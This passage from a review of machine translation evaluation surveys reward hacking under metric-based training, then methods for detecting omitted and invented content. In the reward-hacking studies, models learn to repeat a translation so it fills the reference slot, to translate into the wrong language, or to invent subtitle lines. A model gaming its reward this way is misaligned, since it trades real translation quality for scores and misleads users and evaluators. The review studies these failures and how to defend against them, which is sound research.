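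### When the score becomes a reward

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that train a model to maximise a score, because any bias in the score can then shape the translations. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), Zhiwei He and colleagues trained a model this way using quality estimation. The model exploited errors in the score, so they had to add simple rules that penalised this over-optimisation.

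Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in detail in *Mending the Holes*. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few parallel texts, so they had source sentences but no references. A model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and MetricX-24 scored them. Training then made the translations with above-average scores more likely.

The models got good scores, meaning low penalties, for bad translations in several ways. The examples below come from a sentence about safety in American gymnastics that a model had to translate into Chinese.

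| Failure | What the output contained | MetricX penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated translation | The Chinese translation twice, with a label in between | 2.91 |
| Wrong language | A Korean translation | 2.36 |
| No translation | An English paraphrase of the source | 3.08 |
| Invented content | Chinese with an added clause saying athletes could train without worrying about safety | 2.05 |

The invented clause received the mildest penalty of the four, less than half the 5 points for a major MQM error. xCOMET gave the same output 81.06 out of 100. The example doesn't show how much the clause affected the score, because there is no score for an otherwise identical translation without it, but the total penalty was clearly low for a translation that added a whole statement.

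MetricX-24 and xCOMET can score a translation with or without a reference, and they receive all the texts joined together. A model can exploit this by writing its translation twice, because the second copy sits where a reference would be and matches the first perfectly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, learned to do this in every case, but Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B did not.

Training with MetricX-24 as the only reward led LLaMAX3-8B, a translation model that covers about 100 languages, to take another shortcut by translating into the wrong language. The share of such translations rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX-24 received only the source and the translation, so its input didn't identify the requested language. A good translation into the wrong language isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, but the result shows how completely a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward.

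### Adding coverage to the reward

To close these gaps, Liu and colleagues developed a training method called WALAR. Any translation in the wrong language gets the worst possible reward, −25. For all others, the reward is

r = −(MetricX penalty) + 20 × F1

F1 combines the precision and recall of word alignment. A program turns each word into a vector, using its context, and links source and target words whose vectors are similar in both directions. Precision and recall are then calculated much as for source coverage, with words as units, and

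F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose each of the 16 words in the bridge notice has one counterpart in a 16-word German version, so F1 is 1. If the model adds a four-word sentence about a protest, precision drops to 16/20 and F1 to 0.89, which lowers the reward by 2.2 points. If it instead leaves out the five words about the crack, recall drops to 11/16 and F1 to 0.81, which lowers the reward by 3.7 points. These losses are in addition to any penalty from MetricX.

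The researchers trained LLaMAX3-8B with three different rewards. The table shows the results, including spBLEU, a version of BLEU based on word pieces, and an xCOMET score that is set to the minimum when the output is in the wrong language. Both scores are averaged over translations from a set of representative languages into many others.

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
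|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

WALAR brought the translations close to the length of the human references, which averaged 62.04 tokens. The model trained without word alignment came close to the predicted reversal. It scored highest of the four on xCOMET, slightly ahead of WALAR, but clearly lower than both WALAR and the original model on spBLEU. In the opposite translation direction, it again scored slightly higher than WALAR on xCOMET (72.95 against 72.43) and much lower on spBLEU (13.71 against 20.87).

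Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU score to over-translation. The length of 79 tokens is consistent with that, but the original model's translations were even longer and scored higher, so length can't be the whole explanation. xCOMET also had a human reference in this evaluation, so the table's ranking isn't purely reference-free. If anything, the reference should have made the surplus content easier to detect.

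On a separate set of sentences, raising the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, but MetricX's average penalty rose from 4.38 to 5.27 and xCOMET fell from 73.58 to 72.53. At a weight of 25, spBLEU fell to 16.66 and the other two scores got slightly worse. Too much weight may push the model towards word-for-word translation.

Two of the measures of success were not fully independent of the training. xCOMET is closely related to MetricX, and although spBLEU played no part in the reward, the researchers used it to choose the training data and the weight of 20. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with a reference, gave LLaMAX an average score of 57.25 before WALAR training and 67.03 after. The best evidence comes from human raters, who compared the original model with the WALAR version without knowing which was which. They preferred WALAR in 42%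 of cases from Azerbaijani into Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% from English into Kannada, with 39% ties. The improvement over the original was therefore real, but human raters did not compare WALAR with the model trained without word alignment, so the near-reversal between those two rests on spBLEU.

The experiment tested only single sentences. The same exploits would probably be harder to detect in a long document.

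### Invented lines in subtitles

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate subtitles of speech in online videos between Chinese and English, ten sentences at a time. They first trained a reward model, which learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's weaker ones with 99.5% accuracy. They then trained Qwen to maximise the reward, and it learned to invent content.

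The reward kept rising, but the translations were worse than those of a model that had simply learned from GPT-4o's translations. Some high-reward outputs contained translations of lines that didn't exist in the source. The length of the translations showed no significant abnormality, so a check of total length would evidently not have caught this.

GPT-4o's own ratings improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's ratings kept improving. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training data, which contained only Qwen's early translations. As Qwen changed, its output became less and less like that data. They responded by retraining the reward model on Qwen's new translations at regular intervals and training it to predict BLEU scores as well.

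This is the most direct evidence that a score computed from the source and the translation can reward invention. But the score was specific to one project and was trained to distinguish two particular models, so CometKiwi or a strong LLM judge might not make the same mistake. The researchers also don't report how often Qwen invented lines. GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge here, because the training used its translations as the standard.

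### Changing the score doesn't always help

A common precaution is to optimise for one score and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested whether this is enough. They had Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, write 20 translations of each sentence. A reference-based score then compared each candidate with all the others, as if those were references, and selected the one with the best average. These are the results from English into Chinese:

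| Selection | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most probable tokens) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| By COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| By BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Each score was highest for the translations selected using it. CometKiwi scores rose in both cases, although CometKiwi wasn't used for selection, while BLEU fell by more than four points. The lower BLEU doesn't prove that the translations were worse, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference. But when the researchers compared COMET's scores with human ratings, they found the same distortion.

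The distortion came from a minority of sentences, as COMET and chrF, a score that counts shared character sequences, still agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of sentences. COMET and BLEURT have similar architectures and were trained on similar human ratings, so a translation that benefits from a weakness in one may also score too high on the other. LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

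Using a score to select training data did less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Google model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. Selecting the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and improved every other score. The best selection still varied by score, and models tended to do better on the score used to select their training data.

### Choosing the best of 32 translations

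The document experiments by Mrozinski and colleagues suggest that using quality estimation scores to choose between translations usually improves the result. Choosing among 32 candidates with CometKiwi raised the BLEURT score by 5.09 points on average, though by less on the longest texts. If quality estimation scores generally rewarded invention, choosing by them should have made the translations worse.

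BLEURT can't independently judge CometKiwi's choices, for the reasons Pombal and colleagues give. GPT-4.1-mini provides a better check because it is a different type of judge and was also given the reference translation. Its ratings for the three translation models rose by 10.8 to 12.4 points out of 100. Interference alone is unlikely to explain a gain of that size, so CometKiwi probably chose better translations.

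The choice may have worked so well because the candidates in each group came from the same model. They would tend to be similar in fluency, so more of the difference between them would come from errors of meaning and obvious breakdowns. One of the models, NLLB-200-3.3B, often kept generating hallucinated text until it reached the token limit, and even a mediocre metric is enough to screen out such output. When the candidates come from two companies' systems with different writing styles, a bias toward fluency has more influence on the comparison.

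Selection did not help with every judge. When a judge that listed major and minor errors chose among candidates from ALMA-7B, COMET rose slightly from 72.62 without selection to 72.88 with two candidates, but fell to 71.30 with 32. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good translation, but also more likely to contain one that a judge overrates.

The texts averaged only 138 tokens, and the longest had 1,024. Nobody rated the results or counted omissions and invented content before and after the selection. The study is good evidence that selection improves passages of a few sentences, but weak evidence about chapters.

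Developers now use this method in competition. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a model write a series of candidates for each segment, each one refining those before it. LLM judges then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes won. Comparing candidates in pairs worked clearly better on the WMT25 texts than scoring each one separately. Selecting translations this way could also give the system the advantage in automatic rankings that the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned about.

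### Training against detected hallucinations

A reference-free score can also be used to reduce hallucination. Tang and colleagues used BLASER 2.0-QE, the similarity score they also used to measure hallucination rates, to flag hallucinations in ALMA-7B-R's translations of millions of news sentences. They generated 40 new translations of each flagged sentence with ALMA, selected the best using a second similarity model, LaBSE, and kept it if BLASER no longer flagged it. They then trained ALMA on pairs of good and hallucinated translations to make the good one more likely and the hallucinated one less likely.

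On 500,000 other sentences in each of five languages, the average hallucination rate fell 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. It fell 89% for French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the training pairs. COMET scores dropped by a point at first, but adding ordinary translation examples to the training restored most of the loss.

BLASER was used both to create the training pairs and to measure the result, so the model could in principle have learned to avoid detection by BLASER without hallucinating less. The smaller improvement under a stricter threshold, which flags more translations, is some reason for caution. Under that threshold, the rate fell from 1.067% to 0.271%, a reduction of 75% instead of 96%, and many of the remaining cases were just below the original threshold.

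Two outside checks partly support the detector's results. Native speakers who checked flagged German and Chinese translations confirmed that the detector was at least finding real failures. A separate program that only counts repeated word sequences also found fewer hallucinations after training. Such repetitions made up between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, so the improvement is well supported for that type.

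The method had two advantages over using MetricX as a reward. BLASER is meant to measure similarity in meaning, so fluency should raise its score less, and when Tang and colleagues compared ways of picking replacements, LaBSE removed slightly more hallucinations than a COMET quality score. The researchers also built the pairs once, before training, so the model could not test new translations against the detector. But a fluent sentence with one invented detail usually remains similar in meaning to its source and contains no repetition, so neither BLASER nor the repetition count would probably detect it.

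## How to measure source coverage directly

An evaluator can measure coverage directly by looking for parts of the source that are missing from the translation, and parts of the translation that match nothing in the source. Programs do this by comparing lengths, the meanings of sentences, individual words, or answers to questions about the two texts. These methods catch different errors, and all of them raise false alarms.

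### Length ratios

The easiest check is to divide the length of the translation by the length of the source. If the German versions of a company's manuals usually have 1.1 times as many characters as the English originals, a ratio of 0.6 almost certainly means that text is missing, and a ratio of 2 suggests that the model got stuck repeating itself or added commentary.

A length check misses errors that are small compared with normal variation. Three missing sentences shorten a 200-sentence chapter by about 1.5%, while EuroLLM's French abstracts differed in length by about 4% depending on how much text it translated at once. An omission and an invention of similar length also cancel out. When the subtitle model in *RIVAL* learned to invent lines, its output length showed no significant abnormality.

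Lengths are more informative for individual sentence pairs. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a check that divides the length of the longer sentence in each pair by the length of the shorter. A 120-character English sentence paired with a 40-character German one has a ratio of 3, which may mean that content is missing or that the software split one of the texts in the wrong place.

Another method is to compare the translation's length with that of a second translation. Griebel and Underwood excluded paragraphs in which TranslateGemma's English was more than 500 characters longer than Google Translate's. This rule catches runaway output but misses an invented sentence of ordinary length.

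### Similarity between sentences

A multilingual embedding model can turn a source sentence and its translation into vectors u and v. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the sentence vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. The check in *Omnilingual MT* flags pairs below 0.7.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* compares several detectors on the 3,415 German-English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues collected. The table shows what share of each detector's flagged translations were hallucinations when it flagged enough to find 90% of the hallucinations in the set.

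| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE similarity | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Entailment in both directions | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| LASER similarity | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |

The entailment detector multiplies the probability that the source implies the translation by the probability that the translation implies the source. If a German translation of the bridge notice adds a protest, the English no longer implies the German, whereas a translation that leaves out the crack no longer implies the English. An evaluator could therefore tell additions from omissions by looking at the two probabilities separately.

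These results come from one old encoder-decoder model and one language pair. Dale and colleagues later found that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to hold across the 18 directions in *HalOmi*. Even the best detector was wrong about three times out of four when it had to find hallucinations of every kind. About one in ten translations in that collection was a hallucination. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary text, so the share of false alarms would be higher there.

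Similarity also misses small inventions. Vasileva and Sim tried LaBSE on slight, on-topic additions by LLMs and found it inadequate.

A low similarity score can also mean that the software paired the wrong passages. Griebel and Underwood inspected 30 low-similarity paragraphs from their collection of translated novels, and over 93% had clear alignment errors, mostly pairings of unrelated text. Their similarity filter removed 2.0% of the translations, mainly human ones. Counting those paragraphs as bad translations would have meant blaming human translators for alignment errors.

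### Words without a counterpart

Word alignment, which Liu and colleagues used in their training reward, can locate a gap within a sentence. From the similarity Sᵢⱼ between the vectors of source word i and translated word j, the DiffAlign method calculates how poorly each source word matches anything in the translation:

dᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

If the German notice omits the crack, the source word "crack" has no close match in the translation and gets a high score. The same calculation, run from the translation to the source, gives a high score to an invented *Protest*.

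A long document contains many words that look like matches but aren't, such as a name that recurs on every page. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* proposes CTFAlign to address this. The method divides the table of similarities into four large blocks, keeps the best-matching blocks and their neighbours, and repeats this with smaller blocks until it reaches single tokens. This makes it harder to match a name on the first page with the same name on the ninth.

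The researchers tested this on WMT 2024 translations in which professionals had marked omissions and additions. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a random omitted or added word scores higher than a random word that is neither. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | English-German, omissions | English-German, additions | Japanese-Chinese, omissions | Japanese-Chinese, additions |
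|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAlign on segments | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| DiffAlign on whole documents | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.733 | 0.763 |
| DiffAlign with CTFAlign on whole documents | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.788 | 0.771 |

With CTFAlign, the scores work about as well on documents as on segments. Prompting a language model to link the words instead worked poorly on documents. GPT-5.4-mini's alignment error rate (0 is perfect, 1 is worst) was between 0.18 and 0.63 on sentences but above 0.93 on documents in all six language pairs.

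Even a good AUC leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 0.2% of the words in a source have no translation, and a threshold catches 70% of them while also flagging 10% of the other words. Only

(0.7 × 0.002) / (0.7 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.998) = 1.4%

of the flagged words are then real omissions. A single unmatched word is therefore weak evidence, and a practical detector should look for several in a row.

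### The Language Weaver detectors

Vasileva and Sim tested such a rule at Language Weaver. The company's existing commercial quality estimator, trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs in 29 language pairs, labels translations by quality. It sometimes labeled a translation "Good" when the correct label was the lower "Adequate". The researchers and human translators examined these cases and found the estimator had failed to detect some of the fluent content LLMs had added.

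Vasileva and Sim tried two remedies. One was to train the estimator further on synthetic additions in 13 language pairs and reset its threshold. The other, CheckAlign, links words in the source to words in the translation and flags any run of at least n consecutive translated words without a link. They considered n = 2 and n = 3 and reported results for n = 2. In the table, precision is the share of flagged segments that contained surplus text, and recall is the share of segments with surplus text that the detector flagged.

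| Surplus text in the test set | Affected segments | Estimator, precision | Estimator, recall | CheckAlign, precision | CheckAlign, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refusals and comments | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Chunks of extra text | 22 of 44 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic chatty openings | 695 of 695 | – | 0.22 | – | 1.00 |
| One or two added words | 22 of 197 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
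| Mixed cases from development work | 239 of 955 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Older model's hallucinations | 380 of 380 | – | 0.25 | – | 0.61 |

The estimator's alarms were almost always correct, but it missed most of the subtle cases. CheckAlign found nearly all of the longer additions. It also found 17 of the 22 very small ones, but raised 59 false alarms. It missed single-word additions, such as "breathtaking" in the description of a sea view, because its rule requires at least two added words. Lowering the minimum to one produced too many false alarms.

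Flagging a segment when either detector did raised recall on the mixed cases to 0.75, but precision was only 0.36. The good results for refusals and comments are partly due to an easy test, because the researchers took the hallucinations from translations that people had scored 10 or lower out of 100 and the clean examples from those with a perfect 100. Vasileva and Sim don't report how the estimator performed before the extra training, so it is unclear how much the synthetic examples helped. Both detectors worked on segments, so using them on a whole-document translation requires matching its sentences to the source first.

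### SEGALE step by step

SEGALE, the method Wang and colleagues used on the Chinese novel, is short for "segment, align, evaluate". It works for translations of any length, with or without a human reference.

1. A program splits the source and the translation into sentences independently of each other.
2. An embedding model turns sentences, and blocks of neighbouring sentences, into vectors. The alignment program Vecalign looks for the cheapest way to pair blocks while moving forward through both texts, where a pair costs less the more similar its two sides are. A pair can contain up to 16 sentences in total, so one long Chinese sentence can match several English ones. Leaving a sentence unpaired adds a skip cost.
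3. The program begins with a high skip cost, at the 20th percentile of the costs of one-to-one pairs, and lowers it by half a percentile at a time. It stops when the average cost of the pairs falls below 0.3 or the share of null alignments exceeds 15%. Wang and colleagues take either as a sign of over-deletion, meaning that the aligner has begun to drop sentences that do have a counterpart. The program then returns to the previous step.
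4. A metric such as CometKiwi or MetricX scores each pair of blocks.
5. Every null alignment gets the worst possible score, which is 0 for CometKiwi and 25 for MetricX. The document's score is the average over all pairs and null alignments, and SEGALE reports the share of null alignments beside it.

The skip cost determines which sentences stay unpaired. Suppose the German notice adds a sentence about a protest after the closure. Pairing the closure with its translation has a cost of 0.2, and including the protest in that pair raises it to 0.6. Leaving the protest unpaired lowers the total cost only if the skip cost is below 0.4. Pairing the two sentences about the crack has a cost of 0.25, so dropping both lowers the total cost if the skip cost is below 0.125. The alignment is right only when the skip cost is between 0.125 and 0.4.

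The best value depends on the document, so SEGALE searches for it. The 15% limit may cause trouble with very incomplete translations, because a translation that lacks a quarter of its source could exceed the limit before the aligner has found all the gaps.

Researchers in live speech translation, where omissions and additions are frequent, also use SEGALE. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) uses it for evaluation, and *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses it to compute a training reward.

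### How well SEGALE finds the gaps

Wang and colleagues validated the method on WMT 2024 translations in three language pairs. They removed 10% of the sentences from the translation to imitate omission, or from the source and reference to imitate invention. In another test, GPT-4o merged 10% of neighbouring source sentences without changing their content. The table shows Kendall's τ between human scores and scores from the 2022 CometKiwi model, which Wang and colleagues call COMET-QE.

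| Test | Correct alignment | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter | Null alignments found by SEGALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 10% of the translation has no source | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 11.2% |
| 10% of the source has no translation | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 5.8% |
| Merged source sentences | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 1.2% |

The older aligner, mwerSegmenter, splits the translation into segments whose wording matches a human reference as closely as possible. It can't mark a surplus sentence as unmatched, so it attaches the sentence to a neighbour. SEGALE's advantage was largest for omissions, at 0.33 against 0.19.

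Yet SEGALE reported only 5.8% null alignments where the true figure was 10%. The aligner probably grouped many of the source sentences that had no translation with a neighbour, where only the metric could still penalise the missing content. For surplus text, the reported total of 11.2% was slightly too high. Neither percentage shows whether SEGALE flagged the right sentences, because false alarms can offset misses in a total.

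The correlations also somewhat overstate how well the method works. No human had rated the artificial gaps, so Wang and colleagues gave each one the worst MQM score. SEGALE gives null alignments the same score, so part of the agreement results from that choice. The researchers also removed only complete sentences and did not test translations that reorder the content.

### Two systems and twenty sentences

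Whether a metric counts dropped and invented sentences can change which system ranks higher. Suppose the source has 20 sentences. System A translates 16 of them, scoring 0.85 on each, but drops four and invents two. System B translates all 20, scoring 0.80 on each.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of matched pairs | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average with gaps counted as 0 | (16 × 0.85) / 22 = 0.62 | 0.80 |
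| Recall | 16/20 = 80% | 100% |
| Precision | 16/18 = 89% | 100% |

Scoring only the matched pairs puts A first. Counting the six null alignments as 0 puts B clearly ahead.

Suppose the aligner hides the gaps by attaching all six unmatched sentences to neighbouring blocks, and the metric lowers the score of each of those blocks from 0.85 to 0.75. A then averages (10 × 0.85 + 6 × 0.75) / 16, or 0.81, and overtakes B.

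A can also get the higher score when the aligner works perfectly. If A drops one sentence and invents nothing, its average is (19 × 0.85) / 20, or 0.81. A reader may well accept a missing sentence in a novel but not in a safety manual. Readers of either could judge the translation if recall (95%) and quality (0.85) were reported separately instead of combined into 0.81.

### Questions answered from both texts

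Alignment shows whether a sentence has a counterpart but not whether the facts agree. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, address this with a test meant for people who can't read the target language. One language model lists simple facts from the source sentence, and a classifier discards those that the sentence doesn't support. Another model writes questions about the facts and answers them twice, from the source and from a machine translation of the output back into English. The score is the average similarity D between the paired answers aₖ and bₖ:

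score = (1/N) × [D(a₁, b₁) + … + D(a_N, b_N)]

If the German notice says that the bridge reopens in March, "When will the bridge reopen?" gets different answers from the notice and the translation, even though both coverage fractions are perfect. "What had engineers found?" reveals that the translation omits the crack. But the questions come from the source, so none is about a protest, and invented content lowers the score only if it changes one of the answers.

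The researchers tested this on COVID-19 texts translated into five languages, with errors added deliberately. The average word overlap between answers was 0.815 after spelling errors and 0.496 after changes of meaning. The test was also sensitive to additions with new meaning, but it had difficulty detecting stronger adjectives ("very small" for "small") and added details that the context already implies. On biomedical translations with natural errors, the overlap was 0.736 for the mildest category and 0.688 for critical errors, a much smaller difference.

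The test sentences averaged about 25 words and produced about 3.4 questions each. A document of 200 such sentences would need nearly 700 questions, each answered twice.

*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses questions to compare translations of literary paragraphs. In one version, the model reads the translations before it writes the questions, so if a translation adds a protest that isn't in the source, the model could write a question about it. In 180 comparisons without a reference, showing the model the translations first raised agreement with expert preferences from 43.9% to 56.7% for GPT-4o but lowered it from 57.8% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Since guessing would be right about half the time, neither version is reliable enough to rank systems.

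Researchers check summaries for invented facts by writing questions from the summary and looking for the answers in the source document. Writing questions from a translation should work for finding inventions there too, because a question about the protest would have no answer in the English notice.

### Do coverage checks punish good translators?

Good translators merge and split sentences, move material around, and explain what foreign readers wouldn't understand. A coverage check that counts all of these changes as errors will favour literal translations.

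Translations often depart from one-to-one sentence correspondence, especially in literature. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015) kept only sentences with exactly one counterpart, which removed about 2% of the alignments in Canadian parliamentary debates, 3% in European ones, and more than 10% in each literary book.

SEGALE handles merged sentences well. When GPT-4o merged source sentences, the share of false null alignments was only 1.2%, compared with 0.7% for unchanged texts. But these merges kept the original wording and order, and human translators change more than that. In *When Do Agents Help?*, the best of four programs that combined Vecalign with sentence embeddings recovered at most 77% of the human editors' links between classical texts and their English translations, while workflows built on an LLM recovered 93 to 94%. This was partly because Vecalign can link only whole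 sentences, and many of the editors' segments began or ended mid-sentence.

Three LLM judges then reviewed the cases where the LLM workflows disagreed with the human editors, and found most of the differences defensible. A mismatch with a reference alignment is therefore weak evidence of an error. On ten long texts with translators' notes, a single LLM call recovered 71% of the links. This rose to 93% when the researchers first cut the texts into matching chunks. So an LLM may be the better aligner for free translations, as long as it receives a few pages at a time. The study didn't test whether an LLM aligner finds omissions.

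Only three of CheckAlign's 59 false alarms on very small additions were explicitations, which spell out what the source leaves implicit. Many others arose because one language needs more words than the other. For example, "get" in an English sentence corresponded to *avranno a disposizione* ("will have at their disposal") in the Italian, and the aligner left part of the Italian phrase unlinked. Some cases were debatable, such as an Italian sentence that adds "and hope" to the idiom of keeping one's fingers crossed.

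The evidence comes only from one language pair and LLM translations from 2023, and newer models may explain more. But in this test, the check mainly penalized ordinary differences between languages and the aligner's own mistakes. It flagged about a third of the segments without surplus text (59 of 175), which is far too many for an automatic penalty.

An earlier detector had a similar weakness. For *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022), linguists checked passages that the detector had highlighted as omissions or additions. Precision was low for additions, partly because the languages differ in sentence structure. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeats the evaluation with new annotators. Precision was again higher for omissions than for additions, but the gap was 12.3 percentage points instead of 34.0. In both evaluations, many highlighted passages contained some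 other translation error, so a reviewer who checks a false alarm about coverage can still find a real problem.

Human translators also leave things out. *Automatic Translation Alignment Pipeline for Multilingual Digital Editions of Literary Works* (2024) describes a German translation of Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi* that omits a character's inner monologue in chapter 23. The sentence alignment didn't capture the omission, but a similarity plot showed several Italian sentences with no German counterpart. A coverage check should flag such an omission even if the translator had good reasons for it.

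### Reporting coverage apart from quality

The objection is a good reason to treat flagged passages as possible errors, not confirmed ones. In the following procedure, programs find these passages and people judge them. The table also shows how far researchers have tested each step.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the total length with the usual ratio and search for long repetitions. | Yu tested length rules only on hand-written cases. Repetition counts have exposed failures in real output. |
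| 2. Align the sentences, and list unmatched source sentences and unmatched translated sentences separately. | Wang and colleagues tested the alignment with artificial gaps, but they report one combined ratio. |
| 3. Within matched pairs, list runs of two or more words without a link, in both languages. | Vasileva and Sim tested the rule for additions in segments. For omissions, researchers have tested word scores but not this rule. |
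| 4. Have a bilingual reviewer compare each listed passage with the whole source, and mark it as an omission, an invention, an acceptable explanation or a false alarm. | Linguists have checked flagged passages in this way, but only in short texts. |
| 5. Have the reviewer also read a random sample of sentences that no program flagged. | Untested in these studies. |
| 6. Calculate recall and precision from the confirmed cases, score the quality of the matched pairs, and report all three figures. | Untested as a way of ranking systems on whole documents. |

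The fourth step requires the whole source because a word that looks invented in one translated sentence may come from another source sentence. An LLM judge with focus sentence prompting could sort the unmatched translated sentences first, but each unmatched source sentence would need its own prompt.

The random sample is necessary because SEGALE found little more than half of the expected null alignments in the omission test. If the reviewer reads n unflagged sentences and finds no error, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence follows from

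(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer checks 300 unflagged sentences and finds no errors, the error rate among unflagged sentences is probably below 1%. A translation of 500 sentences could still contain up to five undetected omissions or inventions, so for a contract or a medical text the reviewer has to compare every sentence with the source rather than a sample.
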